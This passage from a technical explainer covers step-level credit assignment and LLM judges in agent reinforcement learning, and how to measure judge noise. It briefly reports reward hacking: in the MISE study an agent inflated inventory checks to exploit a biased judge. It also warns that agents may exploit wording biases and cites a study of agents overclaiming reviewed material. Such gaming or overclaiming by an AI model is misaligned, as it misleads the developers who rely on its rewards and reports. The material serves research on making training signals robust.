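Liu and colleagues also compared GRPO with and without iStar. In single training runs, adding iStar improved success on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, an image-based version of Sokoban. They repeated the comparison over three runs on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations. A judge rates how far the agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, adding iStar raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, and from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 48% and 14%, but they are 0.48 and 0.14 points, or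 about 7% and 2%.

### Good steps in failed attempts

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, object that even step-level methods punish good steps when the attempt later fails. The example bears them out for GiGPO and, less severely, for GAGPO:

| Step | GRPO | GiGPO | GAGPO | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right document, later succeeds | +0.625 | +1.25 | +0.575 | +0.375 |
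| Opens the right document, later fails | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.225 | +0.375 |
| Misreads the right document | −0.375 | −1.125 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| Opens the outdated page | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

The methods scale advantages differently, so values can be compared only within a column. In every column, the four advantages for opening the right document still add up to a positive number. The punishment therefore doesn't consistently discourage that step, but mostly adds noise, which matters when successes are few.

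Xu and colleagues' repair, SCPO, takes the longest successful attempt in the group as a reference. A small, fixed model scores the similarity M, from 0 to 1, between each step of a failed attempt and each step of the reference. If M passes a threshold and the match lies further along the reference than any match already credited, the step earns

$$c = \frac{\max(0,\, M - \lambda)}{1 - \lambda}$$

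Here λ is a minimum similarity, unrelated to the λ in GAGPO. SCPO multiplies c by a weight and adds the result to the step's return in GiGPO. Suppose opening the right document in the failed attempt earns 0.5. The step's return rises from 0 to 0.5 and the mean at the results page rises to 0.4375, so the step's total advantage becomes −0.375 + 0.0625 ≈ −0.31 instead of −0.75. SCPO leaves the outcome reward unchanged, so a failed attempt never counts as a success.

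Crediting each part of the reference only once prevents the agent from gaining extra credit by repeating itself. Without that rule, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 93.7% to 90.1%. SCPO lengthened each training cycle by 29.3 seconds, or 10.4%. It has no effect when every attempt in a group fails. Xu and colleagues also saw no clear improvement in early tests on mathematics and code, where a correct step and a subtly wrong one can look alike. Because it relies on similarity, SCPO can also reward a step that resembles a good one but is harmful in context.

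### When data can show what a step contributed

None of these methods tries a different action at a step to see what would have happened. Zhang's survey defines a step's effect as exactly that comparison:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{take } a) - R(\text{take } a') \mid \text{same state before the step}\big]$$

Zhang shows how to estimate Δ by restoring the state before a step. From that state, the developer runs the attempt onward once with the original action a and once with an alternative a′, and repeats this many times. If both branches use the same later policy, time limit and grader, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of Δ. The restored state must include everything that could affect the result, such as database contents and login sessions. Feeding the same text back to the agent restores only part of it. Δ also depends on the choice of a′, since a search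 may look valuable compared with doing nothing but useless compared with a better search.

Text logs alone may not show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose a search service has two modes, each active half the time, and the log doesn't record which one is active. The agent always uses the specialist index in mode 1 and the general index in mode 2, and it always succeeds. If the specialist index works in both modes and the general one works only in mode 2, choosing the specialist index raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points. If instead the general index works in both modes and the specialist one works only in mode 1, the same choice lowers the rate by 50 points. Both cases produce identical logs, so no calculation on the logs can tell them apart.

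This affects GiGPO, GAGPO and SALT, which compare logged actions from states that look the same. Online training avoids the extreme case when the agent sees exactly the same text in the matched attempts, because the agent then chooses among actions at random. However, GiGPO and GAGPO match only what the environment currently shows. Two attempts can reach the same results page when only one has read the right document, and that attempt's next action will look better than it was. SALT's three-step history reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SLATE, which uses a judge, samples alternative steps from a shared prefix. This controls for the earlier text, but not for hidden changes in the environment.

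Critics, iStar and SCPO estimate a step's effect from predictions or resemblance. Zhang counts these estimates as proxies until someone checks them against restored states, though a proxy can still improve training. Developers whose agents work in a sandbox they can save and restore could check a sample of steps, but a small number of runs would reveal only large effects, since small ones take thousands of runs to detect.

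### Choosing a method

The table shows success rates in percent, first for GRPO and then for each method, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 72.8 → 86.1 | 77.6 → 90.2 | 56.8 → 67.4 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| GAGPO | 70.3 → 93.5 | 73.2 → 95.6 | 66.4 → 78.1 | 66.8 → 77.5 |
| SALT | 81.8 → 85.2 | 72.5 → 77.8 | 72.2 → 74.7 | 72.4 → 76.2 |
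| iStar | – | – | – | 80.1 → 86.5 |
| SCPO | 72.8 → 93.7 | 77.6 → 95.3 | 56.8 → 74.8 | 66.1 → 77.5 |

GRPO's score on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model ranges from 66.1% to 80.1%, a wider gap than any method's gain in that column. The methods can therefore be compared within a row but not ranked across rows, and Zhang, who also audited how such papers report their experiments, declines to rank them. In the SCPO row, Xu and colleagues copied the baselines from Feng and colleagues instead of rerunning them. In the iStar row, the result builds on RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the mean of the others and scored 77.4% on its own. GiGPO reached 84.1% in the same set of experiments, only 2.4 points below iStar, and that difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

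A developer can mostly choose a method by running pilot attempts and counting how many steps start from a state that another attempt also reached. If most do, GiGPO is the safest first choice because it adds almost no computation and falls back to GRPO where matches are missing. If nearly every state recurs, GAGPO is worth testing against it. SALT suits a developer who already runs GRPO with at least 8 attempts per task and wants to change little else. SCPO makes sense when failed attempts often complete much of the task and their steps are easy to recognize by similarity.

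When states rarely recur, the remaining options are iStar and turn-level PPO, which both need a second large model. This is probably the case for the research agent, since it writes its own queries and its attempts diverge after the first search. A fair baseline for either method is plain GRPO that uses the same amount of computation on larger groups. If most groups contain no successful attempts, changing the tasks or the starting model should come first, because GiGPO, GAGPO, SALT, SCPO and iStar all need some attempts to go better than others.

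## Having a language model score each step

A judge can score a search query even if no other attempt reached the same state, which suits the research agent because its attempts soon diverge. The developer prompts the judge with the task, part of the attempt and the step to score, and asks for a verdict on a short scale. The training software turns the verdict into a step reward. Papers often call such a judge a generative process reward model.

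Judges differ mainly in how much of the attempt they read. Suppose the research agent searches for "company history" at step 3. A judge that reads only up to the query can detect that it is vague. If the judge also reads the search results, it can check whether the query found something useful anyway. If it reads the whole attempt, it can check whether the agent ever used what it found. Later evidence makes the score better informed, but it also lets luck and unrelated mistakes affect it.

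### Comparing candidate next steps

In *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Samarinas, Chang and Zamani, 2026), the judge scores search queries before the search engine runs them. In this method, called SLATE, the agent writes five candidate next steps from the same prefix, which consists of the question and the history of searches and results. Each candidate contains reasoning and either a query or a final answer.

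The judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scores the reasoning and the query separately, each as −1, 0 or +1. It checks, for example, whether the reasoning is faithful to the retrieved text and whether the query is specific and seeks new information. A query that is a single generic word, such as "city", gets −1. The judge writes an explanation before each score, which Samarinas and colleagues found made the scores more consistent.

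A candidate's reward is the sum of its two scores, and its advantage comes from comparing that reward with the other four. Suppose the five rewards are 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 1.02, so the best candidate gets an advantage of +1.37 and the worst gets −1.57. The software then picks one candidate at random, favoring those with high advantages, and continues the attempt from there. In this example, it would pick the best one about 64% of the time.

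If a candidate gives a final answer, the judge compares it with a reference answer, and early answers get a small bonus. That score goes only to the answering step. A search that leads to a correct answer therefore gets no more reward than an equally well-scored search that doesn't, so the agent learns to search entirely from the judge's scores for the searches themselves.

Samarinas and colleagues prove that comparing candidates from a shared prefix can reduce the variance of the advantages by a factor of up to T, the number of steps:

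$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{step}} \mid \text{prefix})\big] \le \frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{attempt}})$$

The proof treats an attempt's reward as the sum of its step rewards, uses equal group sizes and makes three assumptions:

- Given the prefix, a step's reward does not tend to be high when the later rewards are low (their covariance is not negative).
- Given the prefix, the step rewards are independent of one another.
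- The rewards vary about equally at every step.

The first assumption alone guarantees that the variance is no higher than when comparing whole attempts. All three give the T-fold reduction, because the variances of independent step rewards add up over an attempt, while a comparison at one step includes only one of those variances. The first assumption could fail in practice, because a search that finds everything at once makes later queries redundant, and SLATE's judge gives redundant queries lower scores.

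The theorem compares two ways of sampling under the same rewards, so it does not show that the judge's scores are accurate. Some of the reduction in variance also comes from ignoring what happens after the step, including the step's own effects. The theorem covers advantages before they are divided by the standard deviation, but SLATE and GRPO both do this division, which gives the advantages a variance of 1 in any group with unequal rewards. The practical benefit of a shared prefix is that all of this variation comes from the step being compared. Samarinas and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and argue that the lower variance more than compensates, but they do not measure the judge's accuracy.

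With a 7-billion-parameter agent, SLATE's answers exactly matched the reference 46.1% of the time on average across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 43.1% for Search-R1, which uses only outcome rewards. With a 3-billion-parameter agent, the averages were 39.6% and 30.3%. The gap is larger partly because the smaller Search-R1 agent is a weak baseline. It scored only 8.8% on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, while a method that only prompts the same model to search scored 31.6%.

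To separate the two ideas in SLATE, Samarinas and colleagues tested them on the four datasets that require combining facts:

| Sampling | Reward | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts (Search-R1) | Exact match | 36.1% |
| Shared prefix | Exact match, final step only | 36.8% |
| Shared prefix | Exact match | 37.7% |
| Whole attempts | Judge | 39.0% |
| Shared prefix | Judge | 40.1% |

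The judge's scores contributed more than the sampling. They produced 2.9 points of the 4-point gain when used with ordinary whole attempts. The judge is almost four times the size of the agent, so some of this gain may come from the judge's greater knowledge rather than from scoring each step.

### Adding votes to the outcome

Most developers who already have a reliable outcome reward will want to keep it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, simply add the judge's average vote:

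$$R_i = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{i,j}$$

O is +1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. S_{i,j} is the judge's j-th vote on step i, also +1 or −1, and the judge votes m = 3 times. The software then standardizes these rewards across all attempts in the group at the same step number, so step 4 of one attempt is compared with step 4 of the others, even if the agent is doing something quite different in each.

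The weight λ determines whether the judge's votes can outweigh the outcome. With λ = 1, steps in successful attempts score between 0 and 2 and steps in failed attempts between −2 and 0, so no step in a failed attempt can score higher than one in a successful attempt. With λ = 4, a step with three positive votes in a failed attempt scores +3, while one with three negative votes in a successful attempt scores −3. On ALFWorld's text-based household tasks, the agent succeeded 48.0% of the time with λ = 1/4, 54.1% with λ = 1 and 53.3% with λ = 4.

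The votes also provide a signal when every attempt fails, but GRPO's scaling can exaggerate it. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and the judge gives step 4 three positive votes in seven of them but casts one negative vote in the eighth. The rewards are 0 for the first seven attempts and −0.67 for the eighth. Standardizing them turns that single negative vote into an advantage of −2.65.

RLAnything trains the judge along with the agent. Each vote earns a reward of R_i × S_{i,j}, which favors votes that agree with the outcome and with the judge's other votes. This makes the judge better at predicting success, but it can also teach the judge to reject good steps in attempts that later fail. A stronger model labeled individual steps as good or bad, and the judge's agreement with those labels rose from 47.0% to 52.4% on ALFWorld and from 86.0% to 88.7% on OSWorld, the desktop computer tasks. The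 agent had already improved from 39.0% to 51.1% on ALFWorld with the untrained judge, whose labels were wrong about half the time, so much of that gain probably came from the outcome reward.

Wang and colleagues found that combined rewards beat outcome rewards alone on both sets of tasks. Training on the improved judge's scores alone also beat outcome rewards, although that judge had learned from outcomes.

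*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, uses the same rule in a system for training many kinds of agent. The judge receives each action together with the environment's response, such as an error message or a changed screen. For an agent that solves mathematics problems with tools, combined rewards gave 25% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, compared with 19% for outcome rewards alone, a gain of about two of the competition's 30 problems. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, the scores were 33% and 31%, but the agent was tested on its training tasks, so these scores do not show whether the gain carries over to new ones.

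These judges need a lot of computation. RLAnything's desktop agent makes 8 attempts at each of 12 tasks per update, with up to 30 steps per attempt. With three votes per step, that requires up to 8,640 judge calls per update, compared with 96 outcome checks. OpenClaw-RL runs its judge on a separate server so that the agent can keep working while the judge scores steps, but the judge still needs its own hardware. The agents in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much step judges would help much larger models.

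### Judging with hindsight

A language model can also look back from the end of an attempt and work out what the agent should have done. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns such advice into advantages, with a method called RICOL. A second model reads what happened from a given step onward, including the rewards, and writes advice for that step. It might advise the agent to pick up the green key before moving toward the grey box. The software adds the advice to the agent's prompt and checks how it changes the probability of each action:

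$$A(s,a) \propto \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{advice})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

This is true up to a constant that is the same for all actions in the state. If the advice raises the probability of picking up the key from 0.20 to 0.40, the logarithm of the ratio is +0.69. Training then moves the agent toward the choices it would make with the advice, until it makes them without the advice.

The theory behind RICOL shows that these values are correct advantages for some reward function, but not necessarily the one the developer wants. Whether they fit the intended reward has to be tested experimentally. In a small corridor task with a key and a door, where the true advantages can be calculated, RICOL estimated them as accurately with about 10 attempts as ordinary averaging of returns did with about 1,000.

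On four tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, RICOL needed about one tenth as many environment steps as PPO with a model of the same size. The two agents used different model families, and RICOL finished its training with real environment rewards, so hindsight advice may not explain the whole difference. The step count leaves out the language-model calls needed to write advice for every step.

RICOL still learned when a random 30% of the feedback was wrong, partly because it limits how much each update can change the agent. That test used hand-written feedback with random errors, so it gives little evidence about how RICOL handles advice that is consistently wrong in the same situations. RICOL also has to list every possible action to calculate the advantages. This works in a grid world but not for a research agent that writes its own queries. The developer of such an agent would have to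 sample actions instead.

*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents MISE, a method in which the agent's own model acts as judge, reading the complete attempt and scoring each action +1 or −1. The paper's analysis splits the effect of these scores into two parts, one that trains the agent to choose as if it knew what would happen later and one that trains it to copy the judge's general preferences, including biased ones.

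A judge showed this kind of bias in a text game where the agent cooks a meal. It scored inventory checks favorably 81% of the time, although they rarely helped. After training on the uncalibrated scores, the agent gamed the reward by increasing inventory checks from 8.5% to 24.3% of its actions.

MISE counters this by also training the judge to match the environment's score:

$$r_C = 2\,\mathrm{clip}\big(1.2 - 2\,|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{self}}|,\ 0,\ 1\big) - 1$$

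Here p_real is the share of the maximum score that the attempt earned, p_self is the share of actions that the judge approved, and the clip function limits its argument to between 0 and 1. If the agent earns 30% of the maximum score but approves 80% of its actions, the calibration reward is −0.6. If it approves only 35%, the reward is +1. Calibration reduced inventory checks to 14.3% of actions and raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 65.9% to 72.3%.

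This calibration checks only the number of approvals, so a judge that approves three useless actions and rejects three useful ones can earn the same calibration reward as a judge that does the reverse. It also assumes that the share of useful actions should roughly match the score, but an agent can reach a perfect score after many wasted moves.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, MISE completed 28.9% of the cooking game's goals in new games, compared with 25.6% for uncalibrated scores and 24.5% for PPO without step scores. When Yao and colleagues replaced the scores with random ones, the result fell to 19.0%, and when they reversed every score, it fell to 0.2%. A poor judge can therefore lead to worse results than having no judge, even when training still includes the environment's own reward.

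### Choosing how to combine the signals

There are other ways to combine the two rewards besides adding them. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed, and the judge scores step 4 of each attempt as good (1) or poor (0). Step 4 scores 1 in one of the successful attempts and three of the failed ones. The table shows the advantage of step 4 under different rules, with the judge and the outcome weighted equally.

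| Rule | Good step, success | Poor step, success | Good step, failure | Poor step, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Add, then normalize | +1.89 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Normalize separately, then add | +2.73 | +0.73 | +0.42 | −1.58 |
| Pay step rewards only on success | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Center scores among failures | +2.73 | +1.73 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

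If the judge is accurate, adding the rewards, with or without separate normalization, usefully encourages good steps in failed attempts. But suppose the judge is too generous and rates the step good in all six failures. Adding the rewards before normalizing then gives the successful attempt with the poor step −0.38, the same as every failure. Normalizing separately is worse, since that attempt gets −0.91 and the failures get −0.20. The last two rules still rank both successes above all the failures.

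Normalizing step and outcome rewards separately prevents the one with the wider range from outweighing the other. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) normalize the rewards at each step separately from the outcome reward, then give each step its own advantage plus the discounted advantages that follow. The iStar results on WebShop also favored separate normalization. But normalization enlarges small differences, so a step score that is almost pure noise gets as much influence as an informative one.

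Multiplying each step reward by the attempt's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) prevents an agent from earning reward for impressive steps in failed attempts. However, the agent also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, where step rewards would help most.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by centering the scores among failed attempts. Their method, PROGRS, works on mathematics problems and uses a trained scoring model instead of a prompted judge. It averages the step scores over each attempt, with a penalty for abrupt changes between steps, to get a process score S. It then computes

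$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde S, \qquad \tilde S = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the attempt succeeds} \\ S - \bar S_{\text{failed}} & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

In one example, the model wrote a fluent solution that wrongly assumed four variables were equal. The solution scored 0.736, but the failed attempts at that problem averaged 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093. The bonuses still rank failed attempts against one another, even when no attempt succeeds, but they average zero across those attempts.

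Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' centering changes the average update because they subtract a constant only from failed attempts. This removes a general push toward failed attempts, which makes the method useful. They argue that centering leaves the average update unchanged, but that would hold if they subtracted the same constant from every attempt.

With 8 attempts per problem, PROGRS solved 74.9% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 67.8% without centering and 68.4% with outcome rewards alone. Across six benchmarks, uncentered scores beat outcome rewards on three and did worse on the other three. With 4 attempts per problem, PROGRS beat four other ways of using the step scores on four of the six benchmarks, and subtracting a single mean from all attempts did best on the other two. Nobody has shown that these results hold for agents with prompted judges.

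Developers can also use the judge and the outcome one after the other. In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads a reference solution that the agent never sees and scores progressively longer openings of the agent's solution. The advantage of each part after the first is the change in score it produces, so repeating earlier work gets no credit. The first part's advantage is its own score minus the final score. The advantages in an attempt therefore sum to zero, and the update compares parts of the same attempt rather than whole attempts.

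Xiang and colleagues first trained a model with these rewards on mathematics problems that the original model had failed in all 64 tries, then switched to outcome rewards alone. The model from the first stage was a better starting point for the second than one trained with sparse outcome rewards from the beginning. Once training stops using the judge's scores, the judge's errors no longer enter later updates, although the agent may keep habits it learned from those scores.

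### Checking steps with a program

Some steps don't need a language model to score them. Wei and colleagues trained an agent that searches Wikipedia once and then answers. A program rewards the search if the tool call runs correctly and if the results contain the reference answer. These checks take little compute and always give the same step the same score.

With separate advantages for the search and the answer, the agent gave the exact answer 50.1% of the time. Merging all the rewards into one total gave 33.5%. With outcome rewards alone, the agent stopped searching and scored 0%, although Search-R1 shows that outcome rewards can work for search agents. The agents with separate and merged rewards searched almost equally well, earning 79% and 74% of the maximum reward for finding the answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from the answering step, probably because it was no longer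 rewarded or penalized for the search.

Sampling several actions from every state quickly becomes impractical, because G actions per turn over K turns require G^(K−1) attempts, or about 134 million for 8 actions and 10 turns. SLATE avoids this by continuing from only one candidate at each step. Wei and colleagues instead use PPO with a judge scoring each turn for longer searches, and report higher answer accuracy than earlier search agents.

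Hand-written checks can also miss useful work. Suppose the research agent must find when the maker of a certain drug was founded. A search that identifies the company but not the year is a good first step, but it fails a check for the final answer. StepSearch, an earlier method, instead compares search results with relevant documents that someone must identify in advance. With a 7-billion-parameter model, StepSearch averaged 36.2% on SLATE's four harder datasets and SLATE averaged 40.1%, though the two agents trained on different questions.

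For the research agent, a program could check that each tool call is valid, that no query repeats an earlier one, and that every cited page exists. The judge would then need to score only whether a search was useful.

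## Measuring how far a judge disagrees with itself

A developer can measure judge noise before training starts, using only saved attempts, extra judge calls and some expert time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a sample of tasks and attempts. The attempts should come from the policy that training will start from, in groups of the usual size.
2. Score each attempt several times under training conditions, with the same judge model, prompt, rubric, temperature and reasoning effort.
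3. Reword the attempts without changing their substance, and score the new versions.
4. Ask experts to score some of the attempts, and compare their scores with the judge's.

A judge that scores single steps needs a sample of steps instead, each with exactly the part of the attempt that the judge will read in training. For the research agent, scoring 400 attempts (8 for each of 50 questions) five times each takes 2,000 judge calls.

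### Separating signal from noise

The Thomson report gives an estimator for the second step. Chen and colleagues treat a single score as the sum of two parts:

$$r_{ik} = m_i + e_{ik}$$

Here m_i is the average score the judge would give attempt i over many calls, and e_ik is the random error in call k. The errors average zero for every attempt, so they are uncorrelated with m_i and the variances add up:

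$$\sigma^2_{\text{single}} = \sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

The left side is the variance of single scores among the attempts in a group. On the right are the variance of the attempts' expected scores and the rescoring variance. Nobody can observe the expected scores directly, but the developer can estimate the other two variances and subtract:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{single}} - \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}$$

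The rescoring variance is the variance of each attempt's repeated scores, averaged over all attempts. To get the spread of single scores, the developer picks one of the repeated scores at random for each attempt, calculates the variance within each group, and averages over groups and random picks. This calculation uses single scores because Chen and colleagues call the judge only once per output in training.

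Suppose the single scores have a variance of 1.5 and the rescoring variance is 1.0. The signal variance is then 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5, so two thirds of the variation that reaches the update is noise. Chen and colleagues use the square root of this ratio, which is about 0.71 in this example. Both ratios equal 1 when signal and noise are equal, but a value of 0.5 on their scale corresponds to 0.25 on the one used here.

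Averaging each attempt's scores and treating the variance of those averages as signal would overestimate the signal, because the averages still contain some of the judge's noise. In this example, the variance of the averages is 0.5 + 1.0/5 = 0.7 with five scores per attempt and 0.5 + 1.0/2 = 1.0 with two, which is twice the true signal.

Counting groups with unequal rewards works as a check on outcome rewards but fails for a noisy judge, because a judge that scored at random would give unequal scores in almost every group. The estimator would return a ratio of about zero for such a judge.

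If scores are roughly normally distributed, the 2,000 calls in the example estimate the signal to within about 0.1. With 10 questions instead of 50, the margin is about 0.23, and the estimate can be negative when the true signal is small. The calls must also be independent. If the software stores the judge's first response and returns it for every identical request, the measured rescoring variance will be zero even if the judge is inconsistent.

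Chen and colleagues use the ratio to screen judges. They calculate it on a fixed set of attempts when they change the judge model, its prompt, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria per call, and they reject versions in which noise dominates. They call the ratio an imperfect diagnostic but found it predicted whether a reward would improve during training. They don't simply choose the version with the highest ratio, which could be a bad judge. A judge that scored reports by word count, for example, would have no rescoring variance and an infinite ratio.

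### How often repeated verdicts match

Most published measurements give the share of cases in which repeated verdicts match. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with unchanged prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, the judge reads two chatbot conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

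Raw agreement can be high by chance. If one of two labels applies 95% of the time, two raters who guess at those rates agree in 90.5% of cases. Haldar and Hockenmaier therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. The three judges' alphas ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench and from 0.33 to 0.79 on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to its source.

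More recent judges have given much steadier verdicts on agents' work. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge assessed each of 2,160 attempts at customer-service tasks twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether agents that had reviewed only part of their material admitted it. The model judged each of 774 runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs.

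Broader questions tend to get less stable scores. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) rescored records of agents' work and found alphas of 0.93 for the agent's efficiency and 0.91 for its choice of tools, but lower values for the quality of its plan and its logical consistency. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) twice scored sets of instructions written for agents. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.76 for whether the instructions could be carried out and 0.61 for safety, where many scores were at the top of the scale.

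A high agreement rate does not guarantee a usable signal. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the rescoring variance is half the rate at which two verdicts differ, so 98.2% agreement gives a rescoring variance of 0.009. If the judge passes half the attempts at every question, single verdicts have a variance of 0.25 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 27. If it passes 98% of the attempts at every question, the variance of single verdicts is about 0.02 and the ratio is about 1.2.

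Setting the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token, doesn't reliably remove the noise. *AURA-Eval* (2026) ran each of three judges three times on agent attempts at temperature 0, and all three runs matched in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning sampling off also makes judges less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy on SummaC fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than one standard deviation across ordinary runs.

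### Judges that score single steps

Few studies have rescored the individual steps of agent attempts. The score differences that matter at this level can be small. *Loupe* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a step judge to help train an agent that searches for facts and images before it plans a video. The judge gives each step a credit from 0 to 2, starting at 1 and adding or subtracting for specific behaviors. In one example, it gave 0.50 for another failed attempt to browse an archive and 1.60 for retrieving the relevant page.

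If rescoring moved each credit by 0.1, the order of those two steps would not change, but the order of two good searches could reverse, because a focused search adds between 0.2 and 0.4. Training compares steps at the same position in six attempts at the same request, so the signal-to-noise ratio depends on both the rescoring variance and how much those six credits differ.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rescored 10 reasoning attempts 10 times each. Repeated judgments agreed 98.3% of the time on whether an attempt met each rubric item, and 99.7% of the time on which step was responsible. Ten attempts are too few to reveal rare disagreements, and the judge read reasoning rather than an agent's exchanges with an environment.

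A harder task gave far less consistent results. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked four judges to find the first mistaken step in failed software repairs, which averaged about 60 steps. Each judge made three passes over a subset of 20 attempts. All three answers matched on 19 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 6 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for OpenAI o3. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, but it also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful attempts.

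Shen and colleagues then tested the labels by restarting the agent from the states before and after each labeled step and measuring how often it succeeded. For 66% of the labels, the success rate did not drop at the labeled step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. With 16 restarts on each side, the test would miss a real drop of 10 percentage points about a third of the time, so some of the labels with no measured drop may still mark small mistakes. But the result shows that a judge can repeatedly choose the same step without identifying where the attempt went wrong.

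### Rewording the work and the prompt

A judge's scores can also vary when the presentation of a text changes but its content doesn't, and scoring identical text repeatedly misses this noise. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each by changing the order, layout or phrasing. They used a structured record of the facts to keep the content fixed. Three judges at temperature 0 scored every version once and the original five times.

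Gemini-3-Flash gave identical text the same score every time. When the wording changed, the variance of its scores ranged from 0.12 to 1.72, depending on the size of the travel group and the quality of the plan. In one case, changing the order in which the text discussed the three travelers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. The other two judges' scores varied even on identical text. Across all three judges, for medium- and high-quality plans with eight travelers, rewording produced 2.6 times as much variance as exact repetition.

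Some of this instability is specific to plans for several people, because the judge has to weigh their interests against one another. Among the better plans, the variance from rewording was almost twice as high with eight travelers as with two, and layout changes explained little of the increase. A judge of the research agent's reports may be less sensitive, but the developer would have to test it to find out.

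Wording can also inflate the signal-to-noise ratio. Attempts at one question differ in phrasing as well as in quality, and the estimator counts any stable reaction to phrasing as signal. At temperature 0, Gemini-3-Flash would get an infinite ratio because its rescoring variance is zero. The developer can correct for this by scoring a different rewording on each call, so that the rescoring variance also includes noise from wording. If this raises the rescoring variance from 1.0 to 1.2 in the earlier example, the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the ratio from 0.5 to 0.25. This assumes that real attempts vary in wording about as much as the rewordings do.

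The developer should also check whether one type of rewording raises scores on average, because the agent could learn to exploit such a bias.

The judge's own prompt is another source of variation. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, left the answers unchanged and added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the prompts of seven judges at temperature 0. They analyzed the ratings with a model from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time:

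$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Y_pj is the rating that answer j gets under prompt version p, and θ_j is the answer's underlying quality, which is the same under every version. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher, and α_p sets how sharply the ratings separate good answers from bad ones. With α_p = 2, an answer whose quality is 0.5 above the threshold has a 73% chance of being rated k or higher.

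Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this model. Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects real differences between answers, and they consider at least 0.7 acceptable. Prompt consistency compares how much quality varies among answers with the same rating under different versions of the prompt, and they accept a difference of up to 10%. No judge met both thresholds on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, the difference between prompt versions was 6% with GPT-4o and 60% with GPT-4o-mini.

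More detailed instructions often helped, but adding step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. When judges rated how natural a dialogue was, reasoning reduced GPT-4o's figure from 10% to 1% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 21% to 47%. Developers therefore have to test a prompt on the judge that will use it.

Prompt consistency measures whether the same answers still share ratings when the prompt changes, not whether each answer keeps its score. If a typo raised every rating by one point, the measure would show no change. Such a shift is harmless in GRPO as long as every attempt in a group gets the same prompt.

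### Statistics that depend on the answers

Some reliability statistics reveal little about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this for KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones:

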